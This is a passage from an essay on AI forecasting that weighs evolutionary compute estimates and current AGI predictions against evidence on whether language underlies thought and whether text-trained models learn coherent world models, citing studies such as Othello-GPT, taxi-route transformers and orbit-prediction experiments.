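The estimate counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment, so 10^41 may not be an upper bound. If simulating a worm's surroundings took a million times as much computation as simulating the worm, the total would be 10^47.

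Shulman and Bostrom noted that evolution had a physically realistic world without having to simulate one. They thought that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature and could be much simpler. Nobody has shown how simple it could be. Training on text largely avoids the problem of simulating a world, because the people who wrote the text lived in the real one. A robot that learns by trial and error can also use the real world, but it has to learn in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating important stages of evolution with robot bodies might take millions of years.

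### What our own existence can tell us

An older and simpler argument for the feasibility of AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did.

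The computing estimate would also be higher if evolution produced intelligence by luck. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, reproducing it reliably means simulating about a million planets, which raises the estimate from 10^41 to 10^47.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Since all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, our existence is then no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. If you began by thinking that intelligence was equally likely to be common or rare, you would now think it about 10^1000 times as likely to be common, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. Shulman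 and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

Someone who rejects the second rule can still look for things that our existence did not guarantee, such as intelligence in octopuses, which are not our ancestors. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and both lines went on to evolve memory and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are further cases. The step from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck. This evidence can't show that the first nervous system was easy to evolve, because all these animals inherited it from the same ancestor. It also doesn't cover the step from a clever animal to a human, which has happened only once.

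Evolution may have involved hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to a series of locks that people have an hour to pick by trial and error. If we hear only from those who open every lock in time, a lock that normally takes 10 hours and one that normally takes 100 will both have opened in a fraction of an hour, so we can't tell from the times which was harder.

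The Earth should be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and humans appeared after about 80 per cent of that time. If there were *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them that early, given that they were completed at all, is 0.8^n. For seven steps it is 21 per cent, and for 20 it is about 1 per cent, so there were probably only a few. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, 6 million years ago.

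This weakens Brooks's argument that language must be fairly simple because it evolved so quickly. On a planet where intelligence happened to evolve, a step that took little time wasn't necessarily easy, and language could have been the one hard step that the timing allows. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument for AI, though they leave it weaker than it first appears. Much of this difficulty doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from text written by humans, whose intelligence has already evolved.

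### Whether one route's cost says anything about another's

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written in 2021 as an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky rejects the whole method of forecasting AGI from biological quantities. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips clearly use energy in very different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. In about 2006, someone told him that evolution took some 10^43 operations, and he dismissed the figure as far more than engineers would need. He argues that as people learn more about how to build minds, the amount of computation required by the most efficient known method keeps falling.

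Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report mainly offers a soft upper bound, because once developers can afford one route that works, somebody will probably take it or have found a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same point, but she still treated her results as a rough central estimate after allowing for other sources of error.

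Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An estimate of the computing a method needs is an upper limit only if the method works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at about the standard he imagined for GPT-4. That guess has held up poorly, since models of the same general kind have gone much further, though with reinforcement learning added. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky expected a wholly new method to replace deep learning, which has not happened, but that he was right to think 2050 too late. Yudkowsky's 20-watt example remains a good reason not to treat 10^41 as the likely amount of computing needed.

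In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that a system could automate that research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do.

### What the three positions imply

On the shortcut view, 10^41 is a very loose upper bound, because the people who wrote the training text had already inherited what evolution found. Current models fit this view because they learned a great deal with the equivalent of two minutes of worm computation. But training doesn't search blindly as evolution did, so it might need far less computation even if it inherited nothing from evolution. Comparing the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

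If the perception-first view is right and developers have to rebuild earlier stages, they could need to repeat more of evolution's computation. Cotra's total is a poor guide to how much. By her method, the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees took about 2 × 10^39 operations, nearly all of them in worms. Counting only our own line, with at most 10 million brains alive at a time, gives no more than about 2 × 10^36. Developers may not need even that many, given how little robot data V-JEPA 2 needed. Sutton's approach could be limited more by time than by computation, because some consequences take months to appear however fast the computer is.

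The scaling view fits best with the anchors that require less computation. If the 10.7-fold yearly improvement continued, developers would reach the short-horizon figure of 10^32 around the beginning of 2029 and the long-horizon figure of 10^37 around the end of 2033. The second figure is 100,000 times larger, but reaching it would take only about five more years at that pace. The later date is much less certain, though, because spending can't grow at its recent rate indefinitely.

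### Current forecasts

Forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do. The evaluator METR measures how long a coding task a model can complete, counted in human working time, and the AI Futures Project bases its 2026 forecasts on those measurements. The project's original forecasting model predicted when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a standard that a system could meet without being able to see or move.

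Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test of invention, he has proposed seeing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the kinds of mental task people typically can. In November, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent.

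In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects on society. A system could therefore meet Legg's standard in 2027 and still take many years to have the effects she was forecasting.

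## Whether human thought depends on language

Supporters of the perception-first view think language came late to minds that already worked. If people can think without it, a machine trained on text seems to start with something thought doesn't require, but starting there looks less strange if language builds much of human thinking. The evidence bears on both whether people think in words and whether they could have learned to think as they do without words, which are separate questions.

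### What the language areas do during reasoning

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people do not think in words. It relies on studies of the language network, a set of areas in the left half of the brain that become active when someone understands or produces sentences, whether spoken, written or signed. These areas respond to both word meanings and grammar. If people reasoned in words, the network should be active while they reason, and people with severe damage to it should reason badly.

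Researchers find the language network by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of invented words, then looking for areas that respond more to the sentences. They do this separately for each person because the language areas lie right next to areas used for other demanding tasks. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* points out that averaging over a group blurs the boundaries between these areas.

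Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, used this method to study logic. (Fedorenko and Tenenbaum are among the co-authors.) They scanned 29 adults, and between 17 and 23 of them did each of three reasoning tasks:

- In the number task, volunteers worked out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. Copying the last number to the front, for example, turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked the volunteers to apply it to two more lists.
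- In the syllogism task, they judged whether a conclusion followed. An easy case is "If the cup is full, it is heavy. It is full. So it is heavy." A hard one is "If the cup is full, it is heavy. It is not heavy. So it is not full."
- In the pattern task, they picked the odd one out of four images.

The table gives the language network's average response, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal compared with looking at a fixed point.

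| Task | Control condition | Main condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Invented words: 0.74 | Sentences: 2.29 | 1.55 |
| Number rules | Applying a rule: 0.14 | Discovering a rule: 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Syllogisms | Easy: 1.94 | Hard: 1.89 | −0.04 |
| Patterns | Easy: −0.22 | Hard: −0.07 | 0.15 |

Discovering a rule produced a small but reliable increase, about a sixth of the increase from reading sentences. Harder syllogisms and patterns produced no reliable increase. The number and pattern tasks instead activated a network that responds to many kinds of mental effort, and the hard syllogisms activated yet another set of areas.

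The syllogisms are the weakest part of this evidence. Volunteers had to read them, so the language network was very active for both easy and hard ones. If volunteers also used the network to reason, and used it equally in both cases, subtracting one response from the other would hide that. In a letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper call for fewer subtractions and less averaging, and suspect that studies done this way would show that language is spread widely across the brain. The objection to subtraction largely doesn't apply to the number and pattern tasks, because the network's total response to them was smaller than its response to invented words.

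Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, found a similar separation between language and reasoning about other people's minds. They scanned 43 people who listened to stories, watched silent films and animations about characters' thoughts, or listened to a factual text. Activity in a brain network for thinking about minds tracked the characters' thoughts in both words and pictures, whereas activity in the language network tracked speech more closely than silent films.

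### People who have lost their language

A scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether they are necessary for it, so researchers also study people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Kean and colleagues tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had suffered large injuries to the left side of the brain at ages 45 and 48. Both performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty telling who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

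They could still reason. Working on paper, S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. worked out 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar ages. On a standard test of visual patterns, S.A. did better than about 99 per cent of people his age and G.S. better than about 96 per cent.

Aphasia this severe is rare and this evidence comes from only two patients, but one clear case is enough to show that an adult can solve such problems without usable grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other patients who can do arithmetic, make plans, work out causes and judge what someone else believes. These patients may still have lost some ability, since someone who scores well after an injury may have scored even better before it.

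Lupyan and colleagues, who think language plays a much larger part in human intelligence, cite patients who did worse. In one study, some people with aphasia had trouble with nonverbal reasoning tests. In another, people with aphasia had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas too, so two abilities can fail together even if neither depends on the other. This reply is a good defence of the claim that adults can reason without language, but it is less convincing as an argument that words never help, particularly with tasks such as picking out one feature and ignoring the rest.

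### People who grew up without a shared language

S.A. and G.S. had used language for more than 40 years before they lost it, so their results can't show whether they needed it to learn to reason. Lupyan and colleagues therefore also look at deaf people whose families do not sign, and report that deaf children without a conventional sign language struggle to reason about space and other people's minds.

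One of the studies they cite, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017), in fact tested adults. Gagne and Coppola worked with four deaf Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who had never learned a spoken or signed language. These homesigners, as researchers call them, communicated with their families through gestures they had largely invented.

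Gagne and Coppola showed each participant a matchbox and asked which of several objects it went with. The sensible answer was something to light, such as a candle, but the box turned out to contain a key. The participant then had to predict what a newcomer would choose. Someone who understands that the newcomer will hold a false belief should predict the candle. A second test used a plate of four cookies that looked like the best choice but were fake. For comparison, they tested deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children, and hearing adults with little or no schooling.

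| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would match the box with a lock, as if the newcomer already knew about the key. They could tell what another person saw from a different position, so they understood differences in what people see but apparently not in what people believe.

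This is suggestive, but there were only four homesigners. If each had been as likely to pass the cookie test as the other adults, half of whom passed, all four would have failed about 6 per cent of the time. Many of the hearing adults also failed, so knowing a language is not enough to pass. The result also doesn't show that people represent beliefs in words. We learn much of what others think because they tell us, and homesigners miss most of that. Lupyan and colleagues note that people with aphasia usually remain good at reasoning about minds, which suggests that language helps this ability develop but isn't needed to use it.

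Number words may help in a similar way. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues asked homesigners to match sets of disks and repeat a number of knocks. They were accurate up to three but much less accurate above that, although they lived in a society that uses exact numbers every day.

Researchers had generally assumed that people don't need language to keep track of up to three objects, because infants, monkeys, fish and horses can do it. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, 2025) tested this assumption with 153 children aged three to seven, 96 of whom were deaf or hard of hearing. Each child watched balls go into a wooden elephant and come out through its trunk, then said whether any were stuck inside. To succeed, a child had to be right both when two balls went in and when three did.

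The odds of success were 2.58 times as high for children who had access to a language from birth as for those who gained access later. Whether the language was English or American Sign Language made no significant difference, so deafness itself is an unlikely explanation. Quam and colleagues had predicted that the timing would not matter. Their result needs repeating, because it depends on two trials per child and the early learners came from better-off families, although the analysis adjusted for this. Tracking three objects doesn't always require language, because fish can do it. But Quam and colleagues suggest that in humans the ability may need typical early experience, including language, to develop normally.

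### What infants and animals can do

Many animals solve problems without anything like human language. Infants may also be able to reason by elimination before they can talk, for example by working out that if a toy is in one of two boxes and the first is empty, it must be in the second. Kean and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed, since some studies found that children failed simple versions of such tasks at two and a half. The children might have failed because this kind of logic needs language, or only because they lost track of what the task required.

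Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people who had little language as children can still learn mathematics and follow chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. This shows that much of thinking doesn't require language. But these people grow up among others who have language, so their achievements don't show how far a whole society without it would get.

### Why separate brain areas do not show independence

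From brain scans and adult patients, we can learn how a finished skill works, but we can easily miss what produced it. Suppose a girl learns chess from a book. Twenty years later, a scan shows little activity in her language network while she plans a move, and she still plays well after a stroke destroys her language. She doesn't need language to play, but she might never have learned the game without it.

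Both sides accept this distinction. Kean and colleagues state that their research does not address how children learn to reason, and agree that language can help people learn abstract ideas. Lupyan and colleagues do not claim that thought takes place in language. They argue that useful mental models benefit from abstractions that language supplies, as when they describe vocabulary as stored culture. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much language contributes.

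Experiments can address this by changing only the words people hear. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* describes one in which children watched an experimenter hide a card at the top, middle or bottom of a box, then looked for a card in the same place in a second box. Children who had first heard phrases such as "on the box" did better than those who had heard only "right here". Lupyan and colleagues add that people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and find it harder to learn rules when something interferes with their use of language.

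Interference studies are hard to interpret. Repeating syllables may make a task harder just because it is distracting, so Kean and colleagues want comparisons with an equally difficult distraction that involves no words. They also point out that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas for hearing and producing speech, not the language network. The experiment with the boxes avoids these problems, but it shows only that the right word can help a child notice or remember a location, and a drawing might have worked as well.

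### What follows for machines

Like the chess player, a language model may use quite different mechanisms to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, but it can acquire both abilities by training on text. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Tenenbaum, distinguished these two kinds of ability as formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce fluent, grammatical language, and functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to get something done. Lupyan and colleagues accept that the tasks make different demands but think the performance of language models doesn't support separating the two competences.

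The distinction is still useful for judging what a system can do. Fedorenko and colleagues observe that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have nearly typical language despite an intellectual disability. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of reasoning ability in people, and there is no reason to think it is better evidence in a chatbot. But even if human brains keep language and reasoning separate, that doesn't rule out a model learning to reason from text.

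Some designs separate language from reasoning. Kean and colleagues cite research in which language models did much better at formal reasoning when they translated a problem into logical notation and passed it to a separate solver. This fits Tenenbaum's proposal that a language model should translate while another program reasons. The research shows that this division can be useful, but it doesn't show that every capable system needs it.

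In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) drew the opposite lesson from language models. He considered them evidence that language is a powerful medium for thinking. He argued that only AI systems trained extensively on language could reason well across many subjects, and that this was because language is so compact. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, hardly more than 30 seconds of low-quality video. Like the summaries that LeCun's systems predict, a description in words leaves out detail that would make prediction harder.

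Another argument that language is mainly for communication is based on its efficiency. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that common words tend to be short and that languages keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. But if Rothschild is right, a code that is efficient for communication may also be efficient for reasoning, so we can't tell from language's efficiency which use shaped it.

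Rothschild treats language models as proof that exposure to text can produce substantial reasoning abilities, but leaves open how far human reasoning develops in the same way. Evidence about people is similarly limited as a guide to machines. S.A. and G.S. show that human reasoning can work without language, which gives engineers a reason to try building it separately, but their cases don't rule out a machine learning to reason from text. The homesigners' difficulty with numbers above three also doesn't mean that every system needs number words to handle exact quantities, since a pocket calculator does so without them.

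## What text alone can teach about the physical world

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because text contains too little about the physical world. The latest version of his supporting calculation comes from an interview clip that circulated on X in November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes, which means a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the model was trained on.

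The multiplication is correct, but LeCun used quite different numbers in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text in terabytes | 20 | 60 to 90 |
| Optic nerves, megabytes per second | 20 | 2 |
| Child's visual data in terabytes | 1,150 | 115 |
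| Visual data divided by text | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The newer rate for the optic nerves is more plausible. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But the child's lead in data has shrunk from nearly sixtyfold to less than twofold, while LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same. Since the amounts of data are now roughly equal, his conclusion has to rest on what vision teaches.

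Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, the same amount as 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns almost nothing. Compression removes some of this repetition. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 2.8 bits per token, LeCun's 20 to 30 trillion tokens would shrink to 7–10.5 terabytes. At about 5 megabits a second, the rate at which high-definition film streams, a child's waking hours would take up 36 terabytes. The visual data is still larger, but much of a compressed film is the kind of unpredictable detail that a JEPA is designed to leave out.

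At the Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun described video as redundant but dense with information about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He has also argued that redundancy makes learning by prediction possible. A child can learn that unsupported things fall only because they keep falling, and data with no repetition would give a learner nothing to predict. This is a good argument that redundant data have value, but redundancy also weakens the byte-count argument, because a child who sees a spoon fall for the thousandth time takes in as many bytes as the first time and learns much less.

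Fridman put a related objection to LeCun in 2024. He argued that language is already condensed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video, and text might hold enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that most human knowledge comes from interacting with the world. He added that this interaction could take place in a simulated world.

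### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind receive none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they learn a great deal about how things look. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who used "look" and "see" sensibly at about three. When they asked her to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. But she knew that other people see at a distance, and when they asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see a toy car, she hid it.

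Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults born blind with sighted adults in 2019, using tests such as sorting animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture but disagreed most about colour, which sighted people find the easiest of these to put into words. If the blind adults had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have agreed with the sighted adults most about colour. They seem instead to have reasoned from the kind of animal, judging for instance that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

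In 2021, a second study from Bedny's laboratory found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to call a banana yellow, but understood colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour because bananas are one natural kind, and two stop signs to be the same colour because the colour has a purpose, but neither group expected two cars to match.

These results count against the idea that the volume of visual data explains a child's intelligence. They are weaker evidence that text alone would be enough. Unlike a model trained only on text, a person born blind can stroke a cat, drop a spoon and walk into a table, and can connect what other people say with these experiences.

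### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what any of it means. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, such as the object or purpose a speaker has in mind. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that no amount of it could teach the relation.

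Their example has two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land but is extremely good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send something like "great job", because B has praised inventions before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful reply, since it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

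Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, which is a fair objection to the practical prediction, although they trained on thousands of accounts of bears and the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from. The objection doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller could still say, as Brooks does of ChatGPT, that a chatbot converses well without understanding.

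A better test is whether the pattern of relations in text matches the pattern of relations among the things it describes. Suppose you had a list of the distances between a hundred towns, identified only by number, and an unlabelled satellite photograph of the region. If the list is accurate, there is probably only one good way to match the numbers to the towns in the photograph, and once you find it you know which town each number refers to.

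*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports a similar result for words and pictures. It compares text models with DINOv2, an image model trained without any text. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, it measures the overlap between the ten closest pictures in DINOv2 and the ten closest captions in the text model. Chance would give about 0.01. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, which means that about one and a half of the ten matched on average.

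They also used a benchmark that aligns a text model with an image model without any matched pairs, as with the towns, and then uses the alignment to name pictures from 100 categories. The best published result for language models of up to 8 billion parameters put the right name among the top five 56 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. So in principle, an octopus that came ashore could work out what many of its words referred to from the pattern alone.

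This is awkward for LeCun, who told Fridman that language probably doesn't contain enough information to build a world model. But the same paper gives him a different argument, that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to extract what text contains. Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on the text that accompanies web images, teaching it to produce similar embeddings for two descriptions of the same scene. Two people who describe one photograph choose different words, so their descriptions have only the scene in common. The beginning and end of a single document, by contrast, also share the writer's style and vocabulary, which don't correspond to anything in a picture.

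The text JEPA has 109 million parameters and trained on 116 billion tokens, while Qwen trained on more than 15 trillion. The JEPA scored 0.184 for overlap and 64 per cent on naming pictures. On the same text, it needed 42 times fewer training examples than next-token prediction to reach the same overlap. However, its training depends on knowing which descriptions belong together, and that information comes from images the model never sees. All the scores also measure how similar things look. A model could represent pictures of a full glass and a half-full glass as similar without being able to predict what happens when either tips over.

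### Boards and maps inside models

A world model should represent the state of the world and how it changes. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a paper on learned physics discussed below, notes that researchers often leave the term vague and recommends simple settings where they know the right answer. Board games are one such setting. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps.

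In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million computer-generated games. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5, D6", and the model was given no information that a board existed. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games that did begin with that move, the new copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

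The team then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the discs' positions from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares. A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the team tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by changing its activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model's predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when the team left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no real game could produce.

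This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can produce an internal model of whatever generated it. But no text fully determines the state of a kitchen the way a complete list of moves determines the board. A later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), also found that the model works out the board by combining many narrow rules, each covering a particular arrangement of discs.

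Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar representations in Llama 2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and used a linear probe to estimate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the positions of places around the world. The estimates were much poorer for places within New York City, as one might expect, since people often write that Lyon is in France but seldom write how far one shop is from another. Probes could also estimate when historical figures had died.

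Knowing roughly where places are is not enough to get from one to another. Most of Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence also comes from probes, with less of the direct intervention that made the Othello result convincing.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers built like OpenAI's GPT-2 to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. The researchers generated three kinds of route, including shortest and random ones, between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns by compass direction. The models' predicted turns were legal almost every time, and the models could plan valid routes between points they had not seen paired before.

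The team then drew the street map that the predictions implied. It looked little like Manhattan, with streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. The team also sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one, as roadworks might. A driver with an accurate map could have found another route, but replacing only 1 per cent of the turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds for a model trained on shortest routes.

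Their measures of coherence compare pairs of routes. Suppose one taxi reaches the corner of Broadway and 42nd Street from the north and another reaches it from the east, and both are going to the same hotel. The same turns are now open to both, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. If the taxis are at different corners, its predictions should differ. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes one such measure. Researchers find a continuation that is legal for only one of two routes, and the model passes if it gives that continuation a probability above 0.01 for the route where it is legal and below 0.01 for the other. Vafa and colleagues' models often failed such comparisons, although nearly every individual turn they predicted was legal.

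A model can do this because passing a test of the next step may require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues use the example of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns. In a version with 1,000 rows, no column can be full until the players have made at least 1,000 moves, so a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, will make only legal moves for most of an ordinary game.

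Streets are harder than that, but a model can use a similar shortcut. It can learn that a left turn usually follows a certain run of turns towards a certain hotel, and learn something separate for the same corner when taxis approach it from another side. These fragments needn't agree. Each works on the routes it came from, and errors in rarely used fragments hardly affect the average loss. After a forced detour, the taxi reaches a corner by an unusual sequence of turns. No fragment applies there, and the model has no common map to use instead. The models trained on random routes had more coherent maps than those trained on shortest routes, probably because random routes reach each corner in many more ways.

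The experiment shows that low prediction error does not guarantee a coherent model. It is less informative about what text can teach, because a taxi model trains only on lists of turns, whereas the internet contains street directories, descriptions of neighbourhoods and explanations of how grids work. Supporters of scaling can reasonably expect such varied text to constrain a model's map more tightly, but this needs to be tested.

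*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) also challenges the interpretation. Vafa and colleagues had concluded that their model was "very far from recovering the true street map". But the model could make a wrong turn either because its map is wrong or because it misjudges the taxi's position on an accurate map, and a map drawn from its outputs can't distinguish between the two. The 2026 paper changes the model's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with Othello, and finds that the model does use an internal map to navigate. This matters for the scaling view because, on this account, predicting turns did produce a map, and the fault lies in the process that locates the taxi on it and guides it.

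### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a cleaner test of whether prediction leads to explanation. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. His law also applies to things Kepler's ellipses don't describe, such as a falling apple.

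Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a Transformer would make the same advance. They trained it to predict the movements of planets, which it did very well. They then gave it a small amount of new data and looked at how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner with little data has to rely on its assumptions, so the way it extrapolates reveals them. Someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples of the forces on planets to work out the rest.

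The model couldn't do this. When the team searched for a simple formula that fitted the model's predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law unrelated to Newton's. They also found that models that do worse on such probes do worse when trained for new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the result persisted even with 20 billion training tokens. It looks for the cause in inductive biases, the assumptions that a model's design and training favour. The wrong biases could produce this failure. If a model can look back over a long stretch of an orbit, it can continue the curve without representing any force, just as one can extend a circle from part of its edge. More data of the same kind would make it better at continuing curves.

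LeCun makes a similar point about human science in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Centuries ago, astronomers could already predict the planets' movements quite well, although some planets appear to move backwards at times. They needed complicated rules for the backward motion until people realised that the Earth is also a planet and overtakes others as it orbits the Sun. This better representation made the same facts simple to explain, and LeCun hopes that a JEPA can find such representations for itself.

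The orbit experiment does not fully support that programme, though. Its model was trained on positions, not words, so the limits of text can't explain its failure. A JEPA trained on observations of planets would also learn to predict, and a summary that recorded an ellipse might predict their positions just as well as one that recorded forces. A language model has access to Newton's law because people have often written it down and explained it. If the shortcut view is right, the model should have more trouble with a law that nobody has discovered.

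### Whether scale repairs the map

In 2025, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* revisited the taxi routes with networks of a different shape. They had 48 layers, the successive stages of processing in a Transformer, and represented each token with 384 numbers. Adding layers improved results substantially, but widening them hardly helped, probably because following a taxi means updating its position after every turn, and each extra layer allows another step of calculation.

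This partly supports the scaling view, because a larger model of the right shape did better. But the 48-layer network has about 88 million parameters, roughly as many as a 12-layer network of twice the width, the shape that *Toward Consistent World Models* used. So part of the gain was possible without a larger model. The 2025 paper also used test routes that required planning over no longer distances than the training routes, so that a failure would more likely be due to the map than to the planning. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

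Several of these papers also propose changing what the model predicts. In one, the model predicts several tokens at a time. In another, it predicts its own next internal state, which discourages it from representing the same corner in different ways. These changes could count as modest additions to next-token prediction. None of the experiments shows that adding more parameters and more data of the same kind would be enough to make the map coherent, and the results on planets suggest that it sometimes isn't.

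It is also hard to generalize from such small models to the largest ones. A large model's training data cover many worlds at once, so a regularity that is not worth learning for taxis alone may be worth learning if it also helps with chess, plumbing and train timetables. But training may also put less pressure on the model to be coherent about any one of those worlds. Branwen's arithmetic about the detective novel applies here too, since the rare routes that expose a bad map contribute almost nothing to the loss.

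### Towers of blocks

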